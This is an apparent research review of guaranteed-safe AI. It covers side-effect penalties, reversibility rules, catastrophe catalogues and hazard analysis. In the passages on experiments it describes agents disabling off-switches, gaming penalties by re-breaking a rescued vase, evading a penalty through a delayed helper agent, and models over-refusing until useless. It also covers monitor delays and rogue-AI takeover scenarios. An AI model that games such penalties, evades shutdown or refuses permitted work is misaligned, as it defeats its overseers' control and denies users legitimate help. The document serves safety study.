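Even these robots couldn't work under an absolute ban on killing animals or making irreversible changes. Driving a van to a house kills insects, and fixing a panel to a roof usually means drilling into it. Someone has to decide which animals count, and how expensive a repair must be before a hole counts as irreversible. Decisions made for roof work would suit a hospital less well.

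Dalrymple thinks lock-in would come from a badly designed specification. Keeping the risk below one catastrophe per thousand years leaves a vast number of futures open, so a system that permits only one restricts the world far more than safety requires. To discourage this, he would compare the futures the system brings about with the futures that might have happened without it and in which its goal comes true. The system would score worse the more the two sets differ.

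Suppose the goal is to put solar panels on every roof in a town that is about to elect a mayor. Each of the two candidates has an even chance of winning, with or without the panels. A system that installs the panels and ignores the election matches the ordinary futures, so the divergence is 0 bits. If it also ensures that the more cautious candidate wins, the divergence is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. Fixing the outcomes of 50 such events would bring the divergence to 50 bits.

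The critic replied that this also penalizes things people want. Suppose bad wiring causes a long blackout in a third of the ordinary futures with panels on every roof. A system that wires the panels carefully enough to rule out a blackout incurs a penalty of log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits. If nobody wrote blackouts into the specification, nothing in it offsets that penalty. The critic also suspected that most ways of keeping the risk of catastrophe low would be highly undesirable for other reasons.

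As a fail-safe, Dalrymple would give the system goals that expire. The critic asked whether this gives up any guarantee about what happens afterwards. For example, a robot judged on one week's results could leave a roof that starts to leak the week after. More generally, the critic doubted that a system could help in ways people hadn't considered and still be unable to do harm, since allowing that kind of help seems to allow harm too.

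The critic also asked whether anyone was working on toy examples. A factory run by robots would be a reasonable one, because it has walls, known machines and few people. A convincing demonstration would prove that the robots satisfy the properties, then compare their output with that of the same robots without restrictions. The same properties, with the same numerical limits, would also have to work somewhere else, such as a hospital laundry, to support the claim that the list is generic.

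### Relative reachability

Researchers have tested generic properties on simulated agents for years, though with penalties rather than proofs. Most of these agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A robot that earns points for crossing a room quickly will break a vase in its path if nobody has told it that vases matter. Designers can't list everything fragile, so Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty:

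total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

The baseline is a state of the world for comparison, such as the room as it would be if the robot had done nothing. The weight β sets how much the penalty matters. Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, reflects how many situations the agent has put out of its own reach:

deviation = (1/n) Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

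The sum covers all n possible states s. R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

In a simple example, a room has two rows of three squares. A robot starts at the top left, and its goal is at the top right. A vase stands in the square between them and breaks if the robot enters. While the vase is intact, the robot can be in any of the other five squares. Once the vase is broken, the robot can be in any of the six. From the start, the robot can reach all 11 states. After breaking the vase it can reach only six, so the deviation is 5/11, or about 0.45.

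Suppose the robot earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each step. Going straight through takes two steps and is worth 0.8 − 0.45β. Going round takes four steps and is worth 0.6, with no penalty. The robot goes round the vase if β is above 0.44.

If the object is an egg instead of a vase, and the owner wants an omelette, breaking it takes one step and earns 1, so it is worth 0.9 − 0.45β. If β is above 1.98, the robot stands still. With any β between 0.44 and 1.98, the robot saves the vase and makes the omelette, but the formula doesn't give this range, which changes with the size of the room, the penalty for each step and the value of the omelette.

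For each penalty in each of their test worlds, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best on a score the agent never saw. Each penalty's formula was the same in every world, but they chose its weight using a measure of what the designers really wanted, and nobody has such a measure for the whole world.

### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability requires comparisons between every pair of states, which is impractical outside very small worlds. Attainable utility preservation, introduced by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, instead gives the agent some auxiliary goals and penalizes any change in its ability to achieve them:

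penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Qᵢ(action) is the best score the agent could still get on auxiliary goal i after taking the action, and Qᵢ(nothing) is the best it could get after doing nothing for that step. The division expresses the penalty as a share of the agent's total ability.

Suppose the robot with the vase has two auxiliary goals, polishing the vase and sweeping the floor, and could score 10 on each. Breaking the vase reduces the first score to 0 and leaves the second at 10, so the penalty is 10 out of 20, or 0.5. With λ at 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the straight route is worth 0.8 − 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.46. The route around the vase is worth 0.6, assuming that walking about doesn't affect either auxiliary goal, so the robot takes it.

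The auxiliary goals can be random instead of being about vases. In one world that Turner and colleagues tested, five randomly generated goals were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. Their explanation is that this kind of damage interferes with many goals at once.

Their experiments also show exactly when the penalty paralyses the agent. The game ends when the agent reaches its goal, so it can no longer score on any auxiliary goal and is penalised for losing 100 per cent of its ability to do so. Finishing the task is then worth 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes if λ is above 1.

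### The choice of baseline

The 2019 experiments compared several versions of the penalty in five small worlds. Only the full version of attainable utility preservation, which plans ahead and compares each action with doing nothing at that step, did well in all five.

| World | What the agent should avoid | Which versions failed |
|---|---|---|
| Crate | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | No penalty |
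| Pacing person | Bumping into the person | No penalty |
| Off-switch | Disabling the switch before it ends the game | No penalty; relative reachability; a penalty for lost abilities only; comparison with the starting state; no planning ahead |
| Conveyor belt | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to break | Relative reachability; comparison with never having acted |
| Pallet | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Comparison with the starting state |

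The penalty covers gains as well as losses in what an agent can do, because penalizing losses alone would not discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that stays on can do more than one that is off. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also hinder desirable change.

Penalizing an agent for differences from the starting state can make it prevent harmless changes. In a simulated sushi restaurant built by Krakovna and colleagues, a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. But eating the dish is irreversible, so under two of the three penalties the researchers tried, the agent took it off the belt before the customer could eat it.

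Penalizing differences from a world in which the agent never acted solves this problem but creates another. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. To avoid the penalty, the agent collects its reward, then puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break. An AI doctor with this penalty would have a reason to cure a patient and then bring the illness back.

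Comparing each action with doing nothing for one step removes both incentives, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline. But the comparison depends on what happens when the agent does nothing. If an AI is driving on a winding road, doing nothing causes a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the AI then receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Letting go of the wheel could even count as the least disruptive action, as Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) observe in *SafeLife 1.0*. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but that rule is specific to driving.

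An agent might also avoid the penalty by acting through a second agent. Suppose the robot builds a helper that will break every vase in the house. Once the helper exists, it will break them even if the robot does nothing, so the step-by-step comparison doesn't penalize the robot for the damage. The penalty could only apply to building the helper, and only if the calculation covered enough future steps. In the 2019 experiments it stopped at the ninth step, so the helper could avoid detection by waiting until the tenth. Attainable utility preservation also measures only what the robot itself can do, so it would not count any power the helper gained as long as the robot's own scores stayed the same.

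### SafeLife

SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley built as a harder test, has billions of states, compared with only dozens in the worlds described so far. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which an empty cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. A small disturbance can spread far. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red ones, but it earns nothing for the fragile green patterns nearby. The researchers measure damage by comparing the green cells with those in a run without the agent.

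Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, then tested them on 100 levels of each kind. Some levels contained spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random. Each table entry gives the share of possible points the agent earned, then the damage to green patterns as a share of the maximum.

| Task | No penalty | Penalty of 1.0 | Penalty of 1.5 |
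|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 48%, 35% | 42%, 21% | 26%, 13% |
| Removing | 76%, 27% | 70%, 19% | 49%, 12% |
| Building near spawners | 48%, 27% | 29%, 23% | 3%, 7% |
| Removing near spawners | 76%, 28% | 29%, 10% | 1%, 1% |

A penalty of 1.0 was a reasonable compromise on the levels without spawners. The same penalty reduced the agent's score much more on levels with spawners, where the agent did almost nothing at a penalty of 1.5. On the last task, a penalty of 0.5 increased damage to the yellow patterns from 9 to 91 per cent, because the agent destroyed new growth to keep the board as it was at the start.

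In another task the agent only had to find the exit. A penalty of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64 to 6.7 per cent, but damage to green patterns didn't fall. A penalty can therefore make an agent useless without making it safer. Dalrymple's mild kind of failure requires the system to stop, and this agent kept doing damage.

Attainable utility preservation did better in SafeLife. In the 2020 experiments, Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal, produced by a program that compresses a picture of the board into one number. They tuned the settings on one task and used them on all four, a fairer test of a generic property than tuning each world separately.

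| Task | Damage compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy levels | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Building, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Building near spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Removing, easy levels | About 75% | About the same |

The penalty reduced damage in every task, and on two of them the agent also earned more reward. This is good evidence that a generic penalty need not make a system useless. But the reduction ranged from about a quarter to nearly three quarters, and the agents were playing levels they had trained on. When Turner and colleagues trained agents on a wider variety of levels, damage tended to rise, though it stayed below that of agents with no penalty. The agent became more cautious when the penalty had five times its usual weight, and it stopped moving entirely at higher weights.

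### Penalties on language-model agents

More recent work applies such penalties to language models that play text games, write code or use software tools. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation so that nobody has to choose a fixed weight. In their text games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rates the available actions, and five copies of a smaller model score each one for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores for a safe fallback action.

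A controller adjusts the weight after every step. With a target of 15 per cent violations, one violation raises the weight by 0.085 and a clean step lowers it by 0.015. These changes balance when 15 per cent of steps contain a violation.

In one game this cut the violation rate from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent without reducing the reward. In another, the same target cut the rate from 30 to 12 per cent, but the reward fell by about a fifth. The effect of caution on reward therefore depended on the game, even though the controller could adjust its own strength.

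Overman and Bayati also tested a fixed weight in a gridworld where an agent has to cross land inhabited by animals, which are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. With the same weight all year, the agent once stood still for 33 steps in winter, even though there was little to harm. In summer it did more harm and waited longer than the agent with the adjustable weight.

The adjustable weight is a sensible way to avoid paralysis when mistakes are small and frequent. But a controller that learns caution from violations can't help if the first violation kills everyone, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the approach is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

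In *RLVP* (2026), another penalty cut a small language model's harmful actions about sixfold and raised its productive actions from about 4 to 13 per episode, but the model still rarely solved the benchmark. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents ask each other for favours that can damage the work of an absent team. A side-effect penalty cut the share of risky favours that did such damage from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. The share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

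### Whether a reversibility rule carries over

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) ran the clearest test of transfer in *Small agents should know what their tools do*. They trained small models to follow several rules, including one to ask the user before doing anything irreversible. The models learned with office tools such as email and calendars, then worked with the same wording of the rules in an online shop whose tools they had never seen.

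Before training, the main model took 94 irreversible actions without asking in 498 office tasks. After training, it took almost none. In the shop, the untrained model failed to ask 7 times in 547 tasks, while two trained versions failed to ask 24 and 37 times. The same thing happened with three other models. Training made them better at shopping overall but worse at asking before they spent money.

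Kovalenko and Redchych suspected that the models had attached the habit to particular tools, so they wrote each tool's effects into its description. This reduced the failures only from 24 to 19, which could be chance. After they added examples in which the right answer was to decline, one model, Falcon3-3B, almost stopped using tools in the shop, going from about six calls per task to one call per hundred tasks. It broke none of the safety rules, but its success rate halved to 17 per cent.

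This is evidence against relying on a model to apply a rule in new domains, but not against the rule itself. The program that checked the models' actions worked in both domains, and a guaranteed-safe system could use such a program to block any irreversible action that hasn't been confirmed. Although the rule is generic, the program relies on labels that people gave each tool, and whoever writes the labels has to know how the tool affects people. For example, Kovalenko and Redchych label sending an email as irreversible because the recipients have read it, even though the software only adds a message to a mailbox.

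*POLAR* (2026) automates more of the check. Before an agent acts, *POLAR* searches for a sequence of actions that would undo the effect and scores the action for reversibility. It too depends on a handwritten description of how the available actions can reverse each other. It works relatively well for small and medium-sized agents in simple, well-bounded domains such as airline bookings.

How quickly and cheaply an action must be reversible is also a local decision. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) leaves the limits on time and cost to a contract. One contract could allow ten minutes to reverse a bank transfer, and another could allow a month to repair a hole in a roof.

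## How to test whether a list of properties covers the known catastrophes

People arguing about coverage have mostly tested one property against one scenario at a time. A more systematic check would compare every property with every scenario in existing catalogues of AI catastrophe. The catalogues should have been compiled for other purposes, so that nobody could pick only the scenarios that a favoured list covers well.

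### What the catalogues contain

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) collects dangers that earlier writers had described separately and sorts them by cause. Malicious use covers people who intend harm, such as bioterrorists. An AI race covers competition that pushes companies and armies into unsafe decisions. Organisational risks include accidents, leaks and thefts at AI companies. Rogue AIs are systems that people can't control.

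The paper acknowledges that its examples of malicious use are "only those we can foresee". One of its cases shows how quickly such examples can go out of date. In 2022, researchers changed a drug-discovery AI to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including new molecules that a list of known poisons would have missed.

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) tried to cover every possible cause of an AI catastrophe by using fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering. Engineers start from the event they want to prevent and divide its possible causes with a series of questions. If the answers to each question cover every possibility, every cause falls on some branch. Critch and Russell ask whether the people who created the AI were a unified group, whether they expected a major impact, whether they expected a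 substantial risk, whether they intended harm, and whether they acted for a state.

However, a set of categories can cover every harm without identifying every scenario. Critch and Russell point out that sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every possible harm, but it would teach us nothing about them. Their category for deliberate harm by criminals includes weapons that haven't been invented yet, but nobody can check a property against a weapon that hasn't been described.

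*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses the same approach for events that kill all or almost all humans. It sorts these events by who intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. It deliberately leaves out falling birth rates, so it doesn't cover the case where an AI persuades everyone to stop having children.

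The most official catalogue is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the series, and more than 100 experts contributed, with advice from a panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. A summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also titled *International AI safety report 2026*, sorts the harms into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as those to the labour market. The full report covers only new risks from the most capable general-purpose systems, so it could leave out a weapon controlled by a simpler, specialised program.

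The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess systemic risks, including loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the code's definition of loss of control, which refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition fits a production web poorly, because each company might still be able to shut down its own model even if nobody could shut down the web.

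Combining catalogues helps, and *The AI risk repository* (2024) combines many published taxonomies. But agreement between catalogues is weaker evidence of completeness than it looks, because their authors read each other. Critch co-wrote two of the catalogues described here, and the newer one cites both the older one and an earlier edition of the international report. A scenario that none of these researchers thought of could be missing from every catalogue.

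### Five properties against eight scenarios

The result of the comparison depends on how strict each property is, so the table below uses these versions:

- Boundary preservation follows Dalrymple's definition and applies to individual people.
- Reversibility means that people can undo, within a year, everything the AI has changed.
- The resource limit allows each AI as much energy and money as a small factory uses.
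- The time limit lets the AI run for a week, after which its owners decide whether to run it again.
- The communication limit allows only sentences from a script that people have checked.

The world model correctly predicts physical and biological events up to a year ahead, but not the decisions of particular people. "Excluded" means no AI with the property could cause or contribute to the catastrophe. "Partly" means the property blocks some versions of the scenario.

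| Scenario | Boundary preservation | Reversibility | Resource limits | Time limits | Communication limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist makes a pandemic virus on an AI's advice | Partly. Infection is a violation, but a proof must predict the terrorist. | Partly. Death is permanent, but a proof must predict the terrorist. | Not excluded. Advice is cheap. | Not excluded. Advice takes minutes. | Excluded. The script contains no virology. |
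| A rogue AI seizes power by armed force | Excluded. Weapons cross people's boundaries. | Excluded. Nobody can undo a death. | Partly. It rules out a large army but not a small laboratory. | Partly. It rules out only slow campaigns. | Partly. The AI can't give orders but may control machines. |
| Automated armies turn a border clash into a world war | Excluded. No drone could shoot anyone. | Excluded. No drone could kill anyone. | Not excluded. Each drone is small. | Not excluded. A war can escalate within days. | Not excluded. Drones can react to what they see. |
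| An AI destroys the food supply | Not excluded. It touches nobody. | Excluded. Nobody can undo a death from starvation. | Partly. Burning all the food costs too much, but a crop disease may not. | Not excluded. Releasing a crop disease takes a day. | Not excluded. It needs no messages. |
| An AI persuades people to give it power | Partly. It blocks only influence unlike ordinary human speech. | Partly. People could take the power back but may not want to. | Not excluded. Talk is cheap. | Not excluded. The owners may be among those it persuades. | Excluded. The script contains no arguments. |
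| A government uses AI to make itself permanent | Not excluded. New laws touch nobody. | Partly. Voters can reverse each step until elections stop being fair. | Not excluded. Office work uses little energy. | Not excluded. The government renews the AI. | Partly. It stops propaganda but not automated audits. |
| Automated companies use up the water and oxygen people need | Not excluded. Nothing crosses a boundary. | Partly. People could undo one company's share but not the total. | Partly. It caps each company but not the total. | Not excluded. Owners renew profitable systems. | Not excluded. Companies can trade with standard orders. |
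| Thieves copy an AI and remove its limits | Not excluded. The copy ignores the rule. | Not excluded. Thieves bring their own computers. | Not excluded. Thieves delete the timer. | Partly. The AI can't send itself out, but an insider can carry a disk. |

Five scenarios have at least one property that excludes them. The government, the companies and the thieves remain open.

Partial exclusions together cover a row only if every version of the catastrophe lacks at least one of the properties, and here some versions have all five. An AI that audits the opposition's donors touches nobody, uses little electricity, runs for a week at a time and sends standard letters, and the tax office could refund every fine. It has all five properties and still helps the government entrench itself. An AI that keeps the accounts for an automated company also has all five. The coverage claim concerns only systems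 that satisfy the list, so a stolen copy isn't strictly a counterexample, but people would still need protection from it.

Whether the five closed rows stay closed also depends on how strict the properties are. If the owners let the AI answer questions freely, the rows for the terrorist and the persuader reopen. If armies also exempt their weapons, the row for the automated war reopens, and only the armed takeover and the destruction of food remain closed.

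Reversibility already rules out every catastrophe in the table that boundary preservation does. This is because the table uses an absolute version of reversibility, which would stop a robot from drilling into a roof. Any usable version needs exceptions, and boundary preservation would still forbid an armed attack that one of those exceptions allowed.

These marks are judgements. One example is enough to show that a property doesn't exclude a scenario, as Alice's food supply did for boundaries, but marking a scenario "excluded" requires an argument that covers every possible AI. Researchers could replace each judgement with a small formal model of the scenario, starting with the rows they disagree on.

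### How long a list becomes when it covers social harm

The table covers only catastrophes, although some of them build up through ordinary social damage. *Silicon Boundaries*, a joint project of the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and Theia Finance Labs, shows how much longer a list must be to cover that damage directly. The project helps investors judge how much AI a society can absorb before the harm to its stability outweighs the benefits. Its "boundaries" are limits for a whole society, unlike the boundary around a person.

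The first version has 45 limits in nine categories:

- information integrity and shared reality
- social cohesion and connectedness
- political stability
- economic participation and distribution
- physical and mental health
- safety, security and the state's monopoly on violence
- financial stability and misallocated capital
- rights, consent and human dignity
- environmental sustainability

Some of these categories address scenarios that were still open. Political stability bears on the entrenched government scenario, and economic participation bears on the automated companies scenario. But the limits aren't generic enough for a short list, because they differ between countries. Oxford Sustainable Finance Group contrasts them with climate thresholds, which are set by physics. A society can raise its limits with better training or stronger institutions, and lower them by neglecting its safeguards.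 If each of 190 countries needed its own value for each limit, the specification would contain 8,550 numbers. The project is still working out usable thresholds, so a verifier couldn't yet check any of them.

This is good evidence that a list covering social harm won't be short. It is weaker evidence against Dalrymple's hypothesis, because he wants to prevent only unrecoverable catastrophes, and misallocated capital is rarely one of those.

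### Using AI to look for gaps

Under Dalrymple's plan, language models that Kolly and Segerie call "elicitors" would search for missing properties and help people express their wishes in the world model's formal language. When a search found a gap, people would add a property. Software that records every version of the list would help them update older properties whenever the world model gained a new concept.

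An elicitor might suggest that the town's water tank could hold sewage and still satisfy the rule about the level. The town would then add a rule about water quality. The search finds this gap only if three conditions hold. The world model must include water quality, or it can't distinguish sewage from clean water. The elicitor must suggest sewage, and the judge, whether a person or another model, must identify the result as bad.

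Nobody has published such a search for AI catastrophes, but researchers have tried similar methods on software. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, describes work by Wu and Lee, who used GPT-4 to write properties for models of timed systems. They recommend that developers first write their own list and then ask the language model for any properties they missed.

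The results so far suggest that a model is better at restating a list than at completing it. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), a model wrote specifications from short descriptions of programming tasks. On one task, tests based on its specification scored 18 out of 18, the same as tests based on a human's. On two others they scored 0, because the model had repeated the description without adding the missing error conditions. Overall, the detection rate with the model's specifications was 47 per cent of the rate with human ones. When the model was told to look for edge cases, its detection rate matched the human one, but false alarms rose to 33 per cent.

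People would have to review each false alarm about a safety list, and every needless property they accepted would make paralysis more likely.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that models sometimes wrote specifications to match a faulty program, and the verifier then accepted the fault. This was less common than other failures, but it is a good reason to have elicitors look for gaps before they see the AI's proposed plan.

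Software engineers can also score a specification by making small deliberate changes to a correct program and counting how many of the altered versions the specification rejects. *Spec-Harness* (2026) reports such scores for a program that swaps capital and small letters. An exact specification scored 0.94, a weak one written by AI scored 0.36, and an empty one scored 0.09 because of a quirk in the verifier. The verifier had accepted both the weak and the empty specification because the original program satisfied them.

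Researchers could score a safety list in the same way, by taking harmless plans, altering each to include a catastrophe from the catalogues, and counting how many the verifier rejects. This would show whether the list is improving, but only for the kinds of catastrophe that somebody thought to insert.

### Hazard analysis

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) takes a more structured approach to finding gaps. Safety engineers have used it for decades in industries where accidents can happen even though every part works as designed. Applied to the water tank, it would go roughly like this:

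1. Name the loss to prevent and the hazard that leads to it. Here, the town loses its water if the level falls below 10.
2. Draw the control structure. The AI sets the pump, and a sensor reports the level back to it.
3. List the ways in which each action could be unsafe. For example, the AI might stop the pump when the tank is nearly empty.
4. Explain how that could happen. If the sensor's reports arrive two hours late, the AI may believe the level is 40 when it is really 10.

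The analysis finds a danger that the original proof missed, because the proof assumed that the AI knows the current level.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a typical AI company that uses an AI agent to write its own code. They reconstructed the company from public documents. Using one of the methods, which checks published safety plans for missing parts, they found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in the plans.

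A time limit is a generic property, but it protects people only if someone can refuse to renew the AI. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published plans named someone who could expand the AI's use but nobody who could reduce it. They also found that the command to shut down an AI could arrive too late, because monitors review its work after a delay. A reversibility rule would need to account for that delay.

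Another of their methods is to look for ways ordinary work can gradually weaken good controls. For instance, reviewers gradually come to judge the agent's new code by its earlier code, so its mistakes start to look normal. Staff may also allow one reasonable exception after another to the agent's permissions. No single change breaks a property, and testing the list before deployment wouldn't reveal the decline.

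Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would probably find different hazards. They also warn that using language models to suggest some of the scenarios "does not guarantee full coverage". They had no data from inside a company, so they couldn't confirm that the hazards occur in practice. The method that studies ordinary work also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the controls, so it leaves out the hostile AI that Dalrymple's list has to withstand.

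Barrett and colleagues developed a framework of prompts to help analysts find how AI could cause a loss of control, and tried it on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The framework covers simple systems with one controller. It doesn't yet fully address groups of AI agents, AI that improves itself, or systems that nobody controls. A production web is a system of the last kind, so analysts can't yet use the framework to test that row, which is one of those the table leaves open. Barrett and colleagues also consider it an open question whether the framework can be used for superintelligent AI.

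### Whether failure would show before deployment

In 2022 Dalrymple claimed that if any of the hypotheses behind his plan were false, people could discover this before deployment, so the project would fail harmlessly. This is plausible if the list is infeasible. The town that wants its tank between 50 and 55 will never get a proof, so it will have nothing to deploy.

Each property missing from the list is one less thing to prove, so the verifier accepts systems more easily and the project seems to be going well. The empty specification in *Spec-Harness* is an extreme case.

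Dalrymple could answer that his hypothesis also requires people to be reasonably confident in the list, and that they would lose confidence if elicitors kept finding gaps. A search can therefore expose a bad list, but his claim requires it to expose every bad list, and failing to find gaps is much weaker evidence about a list than finding them.

Suppose elicitors try a million randomly chosen situations in which the AI satisfies every property, and nobody objects to any of them. If people would object to a fraction p of all such situations, the chance of this result is

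(1 − p)^1,000,000

which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 in a million. People can therefore be 95 per cent confident that p is no higher than that. But an AI that chooses among a billion plans could still have 3,000 objectionable ones available, and a hostile AI would look for them instead of choosing at random. If the judges recognise only half of the bad situations, the limit on p doubles. If they never recognise a certain kind of harm, the search sets no limit on that kind at all.

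A search that covers every case can prove that no counterexample exists. For example, a computer could check every whole-number tank level from 10 to 100 against every demand from 5 to 15. Doing this for catastrophes would also require a formal test of what counts as a counterexample. Researchers could write a test for each scenario in the table and try to prove that the list excludes that scenario within the world model. That would settle whether the list covers the known catastrophes, but researchers can't write a test for a catastrophe that nobody has described.

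Researchers can, however, measure how good the search is by planting gaps. Suppose they secretly weaken a list in 20 places, and the elicitors find 15 of the planted gaps along with 6 that nobody knew about. If both kinds are equally easy to find, those 6 are about three quarters of the real gaps, which suggests that 2 more remain. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers could plant only gaps they had already thought of.
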